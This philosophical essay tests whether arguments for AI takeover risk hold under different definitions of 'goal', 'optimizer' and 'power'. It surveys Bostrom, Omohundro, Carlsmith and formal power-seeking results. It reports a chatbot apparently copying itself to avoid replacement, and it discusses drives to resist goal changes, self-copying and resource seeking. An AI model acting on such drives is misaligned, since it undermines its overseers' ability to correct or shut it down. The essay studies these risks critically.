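# Do AI risk conclusions hold under every reasonable definition of "goal" and "optimizer"?

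## Vague terms in the argument for AI risk

Many researchers base their worry about advanced artificial intelligence on an argument about goals. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI system will have goals and be good at reaching them. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and with less risk of being shut down. A capable system will therefore tend to acquire these advantages, and if its goals differ from those of the people around it, it may do so at human expense. In the worst case, people would permanently lose control over their own future.

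The argument for AI risk depends on AI systems having goals, which is a vague condition. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) sets out the argument to look for holes in it. Its first premise is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". The reasons she lists for expecting this are that goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance economically; that machine-learning methods may produce it unintentionally; and that certain "coherence arguments" may imply that a slightly goal-directed system becomes more so over time. None of these reasons provides a test for whether a particular system is goal-directed. Other authors use "agent" or "optimizer" (roughly, a system that pushes things towards a high score on some measure), but there is no agreed test for those terms either.

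People therefore disagree about whether real AI systems want anything. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot whose testers had said they would replace it with a different version on another server. The testers then found that it had copied itself to that server. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Hinton dismissed the view that this was "just some statistical correlations" and concluded that the chatbot really did not want to be shut down. Drexler (2025) argues the opposite in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, on the ground that evolved minds have shaped our intuitions about intelligence and AI has a different origin. The two may agree about what any program did and disagree only about whether "want" is the right word for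 it and what using that word would let us predict.

### Borderline cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known recent statement of the argument, discuss the thermostat in *The Road to Wanting*, a page of the book's online supplement, and settle on the word "wantlike" for it. A strip made of two metals bends with the temperature, turning on the heater below 70°F and the air conditioner above 74°F. Under one behavioural test, from *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The thermostat passes this test because it keeps the house within a narrow temperature range in all sorts of weather. But it doesn't predict anything or compare actions, and if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

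Whether evolution by natural selection is an optimizer depends on whether optimizing requires foresight, and ordinary usage does not settle that. Evolution has produced eyes and wings many times, but it cannot look ahead. The genes that are common today are those that worked in past environments, and in a new environment the biochemistry they produce can kill the organism that carries them.

A company plans ahead, hires, borrows and lobbies, and it can still pursue market share after all its founders have died. Economists readily talk about a company's aims, yet no one person in it needs to hold them. Departments compete for budget, and the official strategy may be a compromise between executives who want different things.

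Another case is a chat model that answers one question and stops. Its developers trained it to give good answers, but that is a fact about what they selected it for. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo separates a system's design objectives from the goals the system itself has. He gives the example of insects, which evolved instincts that sustain a complex society they don't understand. The same chat model can also run in a loop, where a small program gives it a task, asks for a plan, carries out the steps with a browser and a command line, feeds back the results and asks again. The combined system will work around obstacles towards a result, although the model's parameters have not changed. Anyone who says this system has a goal has to decide whether the goal is in the model, the loop or the user's instruction.

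Part of the difficulty is that these cases differ from one another in several respects at once. Ngo breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each of them a matter of degree:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained only on abstract third-person data might know a great deal of physics and leave itself out of the picture.
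- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible courses of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans do this only partly, since they also keep to rules.
- *Scale*: effects far away and far in the future make a difference to its choice.
- *Coherence*: it is united behind the one plan it judges best, as a person at war with their own habits is not.
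- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

The last trait can vary even within one species. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre's report of a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection forty times, and each time she dragged it back and inspected again. A wasp in another colony learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in.

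Ngo does not claim that his list is precise or complete. He thinks that a calculator probably has none of the traits, and that a GPS navigator has a little consequentialism because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Borderline cases can be strong in some traits and weak in others. A company can plan over decades despite internal conflict, while natural selection has worked on a whole planet for billions of years without planning anything. Nobody can say which of the two is more goal-directed without deciding how much each trait should count, and the ordinary meaning of the word does not settle that.

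### Instrumental convergence

The step from having goals to seeking power relies on the distinction between final goals, which an agent values for themselves, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the thesis its first well-known form. He argued that advanced AI systems will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, he illustrates several of them with chess. If your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources. If changing your goal would mean less chess, you should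 resist the change. By the same reasoning, you should make copies of yourself and improve your algorithms. Programmers don't have to build in these tendencies, because they follow from the goal and some facts about the world. But each of his sentences opens with the condition "If your goal is to play good chess", so the reasoning applies only to a system that has a goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis. He proposed that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People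 have no urge to file a tax return, for example, but people with very different goals file one because trouble with the tax office would interfere with those goals.

Retellings usually drop some of Bostrom's qualifications. An agent may have good reason to change its own final goals, for example to win the trust of a partner who can inspect them. It may turn down knowledge that isn't worth the resources needed to acquire it. Seizing resources may not benefit an agent if its technology is poor or its rivals have already claimed them. His most dramatic conclusion, unlimited expansion through space, concerns a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition. Bostrom also infers that agents are likely to pursue something from the fact that it would help them, and he supports this inference by pointing out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help. But an agent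 can recognise that something would help without finding it worth the effort and risk.

Later writers restate this with three technical terms. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number representing how strongly an agent prefers it. Omohundro, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a program meant to play both chess and checkers, which needs such a weighting to decide which game to play now.

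The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), summed over the outcomes *o*. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility is an *expected-utility maximizer*.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it might encounter. A thermostat's policy is short enough to write on a card, while a chat model's policy determines how it responds to every text anyone could type into it.

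One of Bostrom's footnotes shows how much the argument can depend on how these terms are defined. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it is an expected-utility maximizer, it could use further resources after making them to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, since every check makes success slightly more probable. It would keep checking, and keep acquiring the resources to check, as long as no other action had higher expected utility. A person with the same goal who counts the paperclips twice and goes home also has a goal in the ordinary sense, but the footnote's reasoning does not apply to them.

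### The defence

A defender of the argument can reply that the vagueness of "goal" and "optimizer" doesn't weaken it. The defender claims that on every reasonable way of making these terms exact (philosophers call each one a *precisification*), sufficiently capable AI systems will have goals, and anything that has goals will tend to seek power. If this is true, nobody has to choose between the definitions. Similarly, a heap of sand weighs more than a grain, even though no one has settled how many grains make a heap.

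Omohundro wrote that his drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports his claim in the same words. "Any design" seems to mean any hardware and any program, provided that the system already has a goal. Read literally, the phrase would make a definition of "goal" unnecessary, but two sentences later Omohundro's abstract calls the systems "goal-seeking systems". Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who found the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and wanted theorems, model an agent that has a utility function over states of the universe and takes the best strategy open to it. Their paper claims to vindicate Omohundro and Bostrom only insofar as such simple models apply to reality.

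The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* more cautiously claims that, by default, "most imaginable agent designs" would pursue the convergent strategies, and it states explicitly that this is not a universal claim. It adds that a system will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program that achieves more of its goals when it runs on more resources, although training that happens to reward acquiring computing power could produce similar behaviour. A claim about most designs falls well short of what the defence needs, because the exceptions might be exactly the systems that some reasonable definition picks out.

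When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it behaves as though it wants things: it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts to change. It may or may not have anything like human desires or feelings, as they explain in the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3*. (Soares elsewhere calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense".) They expect such behaviour because, as they put it in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, it helps with winning, and they expect more of it the harder the task. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they allow that Alzheimer's disease might be curable with some simple drug that a very driven AI isn't needed to find, but they think it much less likely that anything except a dogged, strategic system could cure ageing. In *Instrumental Convergence* they write that a preference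 for sharing the universe with as few rivals as possible will arise "in just about any intelligence" that understands its surroundings and its own place in them, whatever its goals. They emphasise the "almost" in "almost any goal", since an AI that deeply cares about people is not impossible.

This means the argument does not depend on whether the machine *really* wants anything, in the sense that involves feeling. But Yudkowsky and Soares reason from one meaning of "want" and do not show that the other meanings lead to the same conclusion. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog review of their book, challenges this step. The reviewer grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

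The argument can also avoid these definitions by not mentioning agents. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that the plan would succeed at some very ambitious task. He argues that the danger is in the plan itself, regardless of who or what carries it out. This version assumes that the plans of real AI systems resemble such a random draw.

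None of these authors states the defence in full. Omohundro considers different machines and Bostrom considers different final goals, but both keep the meaning of "goal" fixed. A result that covers every goal an expected-utility maximizer might have is still only a result about expected-utility maximizers. The wider argument for AI risk has been set out as premises. Grace outlined one version, and Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, points readers to another by Yudkowsky so that they can say which premises they want to examine. Bensinger adds that people's actual reason for expecting disaster "isn't a crisp deductive argument" but a judgement of probability from many lines of evidence. That is a fair way to form a belief about the future, but it is poorly suited to supporting a claim about every reasonable definition, which a single reasonable counterexample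 would refute.

Ngo accepts that survival and resources are useful for large-scale plans, but he thinks the inference to dangerous power-seeking applies only to agents that have final goals large enough in scale to benefit from these things and that follow the instrumental reasoning even to extreme outcomes. He doubts that intelligence alone brings these traits, though he expects commercial pressure to favour systems that have them. The content of the goal also matters, because an AI that scores high on all six traits might, Ngo writes, never try to gain influence if its goal is to remain subordinate to humans.

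## What the robustness argument has to prove

The defence relies on the idea that a sentence can be true even though nobody has settled exactly what one of its words means. *Supervaluationism* is one theory of how this is possible, and its classic statement is Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, meaning every reasonable way of making its words completely exact. It is false if it is false on all of them, and neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others.

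The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man of 1.8 metres, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. If the reasonable cut-offs for "tall" run from 1.75 to 1.85 metres, a man of 2.10 metres is tall on every one of them, so it is true that he is tall without anyone having to choose a cut-off. In Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". For the man of 1.8 metres the cut-offs disagree, so "he is tall" is neither true nor false. But "he is tall or he is not tall" is true even of him, because every cut-off puts him on one side or the other.

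This only works if each word keeps the same sharpening throughout. If the cutoff were 1.85 metres for the first "tall" in that sentence and 1.75 for the second, both halves would be false of the man of 1.8 metres. Switching meanings halfway can also make a bad argument look good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: children ought not to work, everybody is somebody's child, so nobody ought to work. "Child" means a young person in the first premise and a son or daughter of any age in the second. Some critics accuse writers on AI risk of a similar slip with the word "want".

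Some opponents of supervaluationism object that a sentence is not true just because it would be true on every way of making it exact. This objection matters little for AI, because someone defending the argument can drop the word "true" and claim only that the argument holds under every reasonable definition.

### Coverage and derivation

The argument for AI risk has two premises, that advanced AI systems will have goals and that whatever has goals tends to seek power. Both premises use the word "goal", so any definition of it has to support two claims. The *coverage claim* is that the advanced AI systems people will build fit the definition. The *derivation claim* is that whatever fits the definition tends to seek power. This report introduces the labels and the split to reconstruct what people who rely on the robustness argument would have to show.

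Coverage and derivation must hold on the same definition. *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) distinguishes two accounts of when an argument with vague words is valid. Both use "precisifications", which are ways of making the vague words precise. On the "global" account, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true under all precisifications whenever its premises are. On the "local" account, which Varzi favours, the argument must preserve truth under each precisification separately. The local account is more useful here because it lets a reader check whether both premises hold on a single definition. If coverage holds only on a loose definition and derivation only on a strict one, no definition makes both premises true, even if each sounds plausible alone.

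We can illustrate how large the error can be with invented numbers. Suppose that 95 per cent of advanced systems fit a wide definition, under which anything that corrects its course has a goal, and that we can show only 5 per cent of these systems to be power-seekers from that definition alone. Suppose also that 10 per cent of advanced systems fit a narrow definition, which requires long-range planning towards one ranked set of outcomes, and that we can show 90 per cent of these to be power-seekers.

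| Definition (all figures invented) | Coverage | Derivation | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide | 0.95 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Narrow | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Coverage from the wide, derivation from the narrow | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 0.86 (spurious) |

Each genuine product is a lower bound on the share of advanced systems that seek power. The wide definition gives at least 5 per cent and the narrow one at least 9 per cent. These bounds are compatible, since reasoning from the wide definition alone may miss power-seekers that the narrow one picks out. The best-supported lower bound is therefore 9 per cent.

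An author could arrive at the unsupported figure of 0.86 without noticing, by using everyday examples such as thermostats and chess programs to defend coverage, then a theorem about expected-utility maximizers to defend derivation. Even the correct figure of 9 per cent would mean many power-seekers if people run a great many advanced systems.

The example also shows why a very general derivation result would not be enough. Suppose somebody proved that anything with a goal, under any definition of "goal", seeks power. We would still not know whether a given chat model has a goal under any of those definitions.

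### One definition is enough

The main worry about AI risk is that humans will lose power to AI systems. The argument for this conclusion has two premises, that advanced AI systems have goals and that anything with goals tends to seek power. The word "goal" appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. So the conclusion follows if both premises are true under even one definition of "goal", whether or not they are true under the others.

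A defender who promises that the risk argument works on every reasonable definition is promising much more than the argument requires. A critic who shows that it fails on one definition still leaves other ways to reach the conclusion. For example, a convincing proof that language models feel no desire would refute the version of the argument in which "goal" means felt desire, but not the version about systems that reliably steer towards results.

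Bales (2024) comes close to this point in a footnote to *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He is responding to an objection, which draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, that a system cannot be goal-driven unless it "gives a damn", which requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this objection should shift our views somewhat. But he is unsure whether the worry about AI depends on goals of that kind, since other ways of being goal-driven may be enough.

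The definition that links the premises need not be a reasonable sharpening of "goal". Suppose engineers discovered that systems trained for long enough on open-ended tasks nearly always start to hoard computing power. "Trained for long enough on open-ended tasks" could then link the premises, even though nobody defines a goal that way. But the link does need evidence of its own. If we define a goal-directed system as one that tends to seek power, derivation is trivially true, but the coverage claim just restates the conclusion.

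The systems also don't all have to fit the same description. Some may plan explicitly, while others have habits that training happened to reward. If each group has its own derivation claim, the groups' lower bounds can be added, as long as no system is counted twice.

The argument needs to hold under every reasonable definition only when someone claims that AI systems will have goals, and will therefore seek power, without saying which sense of "goal" they mean. Readers can't check the coverage and derivation premises on the intended definition because they don't know what it is, so they can rely on the claim only if both premises are true on every reasonable definition. Someone who names a definition needs to defend the premises only on that definition, but can no longer tell a critic that it doesn't matter what "goal" means.

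### Who decides which definitions are reasonable

A claim about every reasonable definition needs a standard for what is reasonable. Fine helps only partly, since he officially treats admissibility as a basic notion and does not define it. He does explain that making a word more precise, unlike changing its meaning, settles open cases without altering those already settled.

Fine's standard rules out some definitions of "goal" because they change the subject. One is that only exact expected-utility maximizers have goals. A person saving up for a house clearly has a goal, but under this definition they almost certainly have none, because real people do not choose that consistently. Another is that anything that ends up somewhere has the goal of being there. This definition gives a goal to a stone lying at the bottom of a hill, which clearly has none.

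Fine also requires a precisification to respect certain connections between cases. If Herbert counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Similarly, if a GPS navigator has a goal, so does any system that has more of each of Ngo's six traits than the navigator does. But in most pairs of systems, neither has more of all six traits, so the requirement doesn't settle whether one has a goal if the other does.

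The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser standard, under which we judge precise definitions of a word by how simple and fruitful they are and how well they conserve existing usage. The best balance of these sometimes turns clear cases of the word into clear non-cases. By this standard, the definition in terms of expected utility could well count as reasonable, because people can prove theorems with it. Whether the defence has to address that definition therefore depends on the standard. Because "reasonable" is itself vague, a critic can always propose another borderline definition, which a defender can always reject as unreasonable.

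A defender can shorten the list in a principled way by considering only definitions that very capable systems must meet. Thermostats aren't dangerous, so it hardly matters if the argument fails for a sense of "goal" that only thermostats satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares reason roughly this way when they expect goal-like behaviour because it helps with winning. Suppose we define having a goal as reliably getting past obstacles to a difficult result. A system without this ability could not run a long research project by itself, so any system that can run one would almost certainly meet the definition.

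The restriction does not help with derivation, though. The defender still has to show that a system that gets past obstacles in a research project will also seek power beyond what the project requires. A system might be very persistent within its task and indifferent to everything outside it. Coverage also now depends on what people will build, since a company could have human managers set each intermediate step and never build a system that meets the definition.

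A defender might instead count something as a goal only if unlimited resources would serve it better. It is then easier to argue that the risk conclusions follow from having goals, but it is an open question whether the systems people build will have any. Both definitions make one claim easier to defend and the other harder.

### Agreement among models in science

Scientists also trust a result more when it holds under different assumptions. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reconstructs a method that the biologist Richard Levins described in 1966 and the philosopher William Wimsatt later championed. Population biologists have no fundamental theory that lets them calculate how much each simplification distorts a model. So they build several models of the same thing, each false in some detail, and look for predictions that the models share. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection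 of independent lies". For Wimsatt, the purpose is to distinguish what is real from artefacts of a particular representation.

In the simplest model of Weisberg's predator-prey example, the prey population *V* grows at the rate *rV* − *aVP* and the predator population *P* at the rate *baVP* − *mP*. Here *r* is the birth rate of the prey, *m* the death rate of the predators, *a* the rate at which predators catch prey, and *b* the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. Setting both growth rates to zero gives average populations of *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*), so the ratio of predators to prey is *rb*/*m*. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, which reduces this ratio and so helps the prey relative to the predators.

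Now suppose that the environment can support at most *K* prey. The populations no longer oscillate for ever, so that prediction was an artefact of the simple model. But the ratio of predators to prey, now *r*(*abK* − *m*)/(*aKm*), still falls when someone sprays. It also falls in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat. Biologists call this result the Volterra principle.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober attacked the method in 1993. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) reports that they concluded the idea "lacks proper definition". According to Weisberg's summary, they distinguished three situations: we may know that one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. Agreement among all the models guarantees a true result only if we know that one of them is true. Otherwise they may all share the same mistake, so their agreement proves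 little.

Levins replied that he had never meant to do without observation, which scientists use both to choose the core of their models and to test the predictions. Weisberg answers that the method yields a conditional statement: other things being equal, if a certain causal structure is present, a certain result follows. In the example, the structure is that prey growth mostly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey. Anyone making a prediction about a particular lake must still find out whether it has that structure and whether something else there overrides the effect.

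Similarly, an argument about AI that works on five definitions of "goal" supports its conclusion only for systems that fit at least one of them. Agreement among the definitions cannot establish the coverage claim, which is that real systems fit at least one definition. The counterpart to Orzack and Sober's condition is knowing that advanced systems fit at least one of the five, even if we don't know which. Agreement among all five is very valuable if we know this, but worth little if advanced systems might fit none of them.

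Agreement also counts for less when the results have a common source. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that most published power-seeking theorems build on a single model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper as the exception. Theorems that share a model are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that even in science, probabilistic independence among models cannot satisfactorily explain why their agreement should count as evidence.

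### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Tends to seek power" can also be read as claims of very different strength. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims. The *usefulness claim* is that power would help achieve most final goals. The *pursuit claim* is that agents with most final goals would seek power, even after weighing the drawbacks and risks. Gallow objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve their ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the wealth is not worth the time and the attempt might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk.

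The strength of even the usefulness claim depends on what "power" means. If it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, power is useful by definition, but the claim is empty. Gallow remarks that birthday candles are useful too, if they have no drawbacks. If "power" means having more options, the claim is no longer empty, but it isn't always true, because more options take longer to consider and may provoke resentment in people who have fewer. An author who uses the first meaning to argue that power is useful, and then warns of AI systems that take over factories, has switched definitions of "power", just as others switch definitions of "goal".

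Gallow finds a similar equivocation in the claim that an AI "will be incentivised" to do something. The claim can mean that succeeding at it would be useful to the AI, which is easy to show, or that trying to do it would be rational, which is what matters for predicting the AI's behaviour.

Some people reply that a superintelligent agent will face low costs in acquiring resources. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires. Gallow's answer seems only half right. A more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants, and the chance of failure was part of Gallow's own case against trying to become a billionaire. But acquiring resources also takes time the agent could spend on other things, and how much that matters depends on its goals. Gallow's formal tests support only parts of the pursuit claim.

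Thorstad thinks the argument for AI risk also needs a stronger claim. This *catastrophic pursuit claim* is that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a degree that, if successful, permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a modest way of pursuing power. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek control over all of humanity, and for most people the reason isn't only that they expect to fail. Showing that AI systems would seek some power is therefore the smaller part of the argument. One must also show that nothing else they value would stop them from seeking enough to disempower humanity.

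In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung reasons in a single sentence that because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, AI with such goals will try to do it. Dung's premise is stronger than the claim that power in general is useful, so the conclusion requires a smaller inference. But Gallow disputes the inference from "useful" to "will try".

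### Where the three claims enter the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the argument for AI risk one of its most careful formulations. Thorstad restates it as six premises about what will be the case by 2070:

1. *Possibility*: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant sense.
2. *Incentives*: there will be strong incentives to build them.
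3. *Alignment difficulty*: building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. *Power-seeking*: some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. *Disempowerment*: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. *Catastrophe*: this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

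In Carlsmith's original, each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

The coverage claim appears in the premise about possibility, in the word "agentic". Carlsmith restricts the argument to agentic systems rather than claiming that every advanced AI will be one, and then has to show that people can build such systems and will want to. This approach is fair because it turns a question about the meaning of a word into one about engineering and economics. But the later premises must then use "agentic" in the same sense. If companies have strong incentives to build agents only in the sense of software that completes multi-step tasks, it's no use showing that agents in a more demanding sense would seek power.

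The usefulness claim supports the premise about alignment difficulty. According to Thorstad, authors defend that premise by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would *not* be valuable. They defend the power-seeking premise by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, but that premise needs the pursuit claim. Thorstad holds that they need the catastrophic pursuit claim to argue for disempowerment and catastrophe.

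He may be asking for slightly too much here. His claim covers a wide range of agents, while the power-seeking premise covers only *some* misaligned systems. If one system in a thousand sought total control and got it, humanity would still lose power. But anyone who relied on that rare case could no longer appeal to what agents with most goals would do, and would need another reason to expect such a system to exist and succeed.

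The meaning of "misaligned" can shift within an argument, just as the meaning of "goal" can. Thorstad observes that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on a broad definition, and that it would not be surprising if people deployed such systems. But such a system need not threaten anyone. A dangerous one would have to place far too little weight on human disempowerment, or value something else so strongly that it outweighed this concern. Showing that misalignment is likely in the broad sense and would be disastrous in the extreme sense does not establish both claims under a single definition.

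### What humans would lose

The outcome needs a definition as well. Bales first distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, and *power-to* is the ability to do a broad range of things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is thereby disempowered. But one party can gain power-to without disempowering anyone. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients may also be able to do more.

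Instrumental convergence is about power-to, since it concerns whatever helps an agent reach its goals. So even if AI systems will gain power, it doesn't follow that humans will lose it. Bales points out that this inference switches from one kind of power to the other. A better argument has to explain how AI systems would get or use their power-to at human expense, for instance by taking scarce resources or controlling people who might otherwise shut them down.

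Bales then separates three things that "human disempowerment" can mean:

- *Domination*: AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Not all power over others is illegitimate. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.
- *Incapacitation*: humans lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social connections.
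- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

An AI could gain power over people without making them worse off. If it grew rich, it could direct a great deal of human labour by paying wages, and the people it employed might live well. Bales thinks it matters a great deal whether the systems have *broadly-scoped* goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system with the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has reason to treat even minor human interference as a threat and to want civilisation's resources for itself. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one trade within the next minute has no such reason. Both systems have goals under almost any definition, so an argument that derives disenfranchisement from AI systems having goals also needs a claim about scope,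 either in the definition of "goal" or as a further premise with its own evidence.

Bales argues that even an AI with broad goals would have reason to seek power over humans only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. An AI that is too weak can't control people, and one that is strong enough may have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. An AI between these extremes may do better through peaceful trade than force, since humans with their own AI systems could retaliate against an attack. Bales also mentions a possibility that does not depend on the catastrophic pursuit claim. Many systems with narrow goals, each using its power in minor ways, might together leave humans with little influence, even if none of them aimed to. An argument for this outcome would need a premise about how such systems interact, which Bales leaves for separate work.

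## Goals as utility functions over outcomes

The most exact definition of "goal" in this debate comes from decision theory, where having a goal means maximizing the expected value of a utility function over final outcomes. Whether advanced AI systems would have to behave this way is a separate dispute. But for systems that do, people can try to prove or refute the derivation claim, because anyone who knows the utility function and the available options can calculate what the system will choose.

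But nobody knows the utility function of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Defenders of instrumental convergence hope that this won't matter much, because gaining power would be the best choice under most utility functions. Two philosophers have checked this by treating the utility function as randomly drawn and working out which choices are then likely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal on several definitions of power. Gallow uses almost the same definition of "goal" but concludes that most items on Bostrom's list are not convergent.

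### A goal drawn at random

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). A *strategy* specifies what the agent will do at each choice, possibly at random. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and this list of probabilities is a *lottery*. At any point in the tree, the agent therefore has a set of available lotteries, and an expected-utility maximizer values its position by the best lottery in that set.

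Suppose an agent is in front of a cabinet that holds a red, a blue and a green prize. It gets the red prize unless it picks up a key, which lets it open the cabinet and take whichever prize it likes. Picking up the key therefore expands the lotteries available to it from only "red for certain" to any mixture of the three prizes.

To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney places three conditions on the random draw:

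- *Symmetry*: exchanging the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, so no outcome has a head start.
- *Regularity*: every region in the space of possible utility functions has some probability, so we cannot rule out any kind of goal in advance.
- *Non-uniformity*: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goal to speak of.

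*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) also relies on exchanging values between states, but for agents that collect rewards over time. Tarsney assumes only the three conditions and doesn't claim that training produces goals this way.

Suppose we rank positions in the tree by how much power they give. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent, given two options, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets the three conditions.

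### Four definitions of power

Informally, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes "wider" exact in four ways:

| Definition | Option A gives more power than option B if | Strongest convergence that holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | A's lotteries include all of B's and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | all of B's lotteries lie inside A's set and away from its edge | Absolute |
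| Permuted inclusion | A's lotteries include a relabelled copy of B's and some others | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies inside A's set and away from its edge | Strict |

The cabinet is a case of inclusion because the agent can have everything with the key that it can have without it. Taking the key therefore never lowers the value of its best lottery, and sometimes the key is strictly better. Because the agent can randomize, its set of lotteries is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. A flat surface can therefore separate any lottery available only with the key from the smaller set available without it. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions give the same ranking, so by regularity the key is strictly better with some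 positive probability. In all other cases the agent is indifferent and picks at random. If no two prizes tie, the agent takes the key with probability 5/6, because two thirds of random agents prefer blue or green to red and half of the remaining third take the key anyway.

The example illustrates interiority if an agent without the key instead gets one of the three prizes at random, each with equal probability. An agent with the key could shift a little probability from any prize to any other. Unless it values all three equally, at least one of these shifts is an improvement, so it takes the key. To get the key, every random agent in this example would accept any risk below one in three of ending up with its least favourite prize.

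This goes beyond the usefulness claim because it predicts a choice. In the case of interiority, it predicts that the agent will give up something for power, though how much depends on its utility function.

Tarsney admits these two results are fairly elementary, but thinks they support several familiar claims about convergence. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and an agent that survived could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as destruction. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can always act as it would have without it. More money or computing power might improve an agent's prospects whatever it wants, which would be a case of interiority, but this claim requires a good deal of idealization. The larger difficulty is that most real choices rule out some options. An agent that spends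 a year acquiring computers can't spend that year doing anything else, so neither choice's set of lotteries contains the other's.

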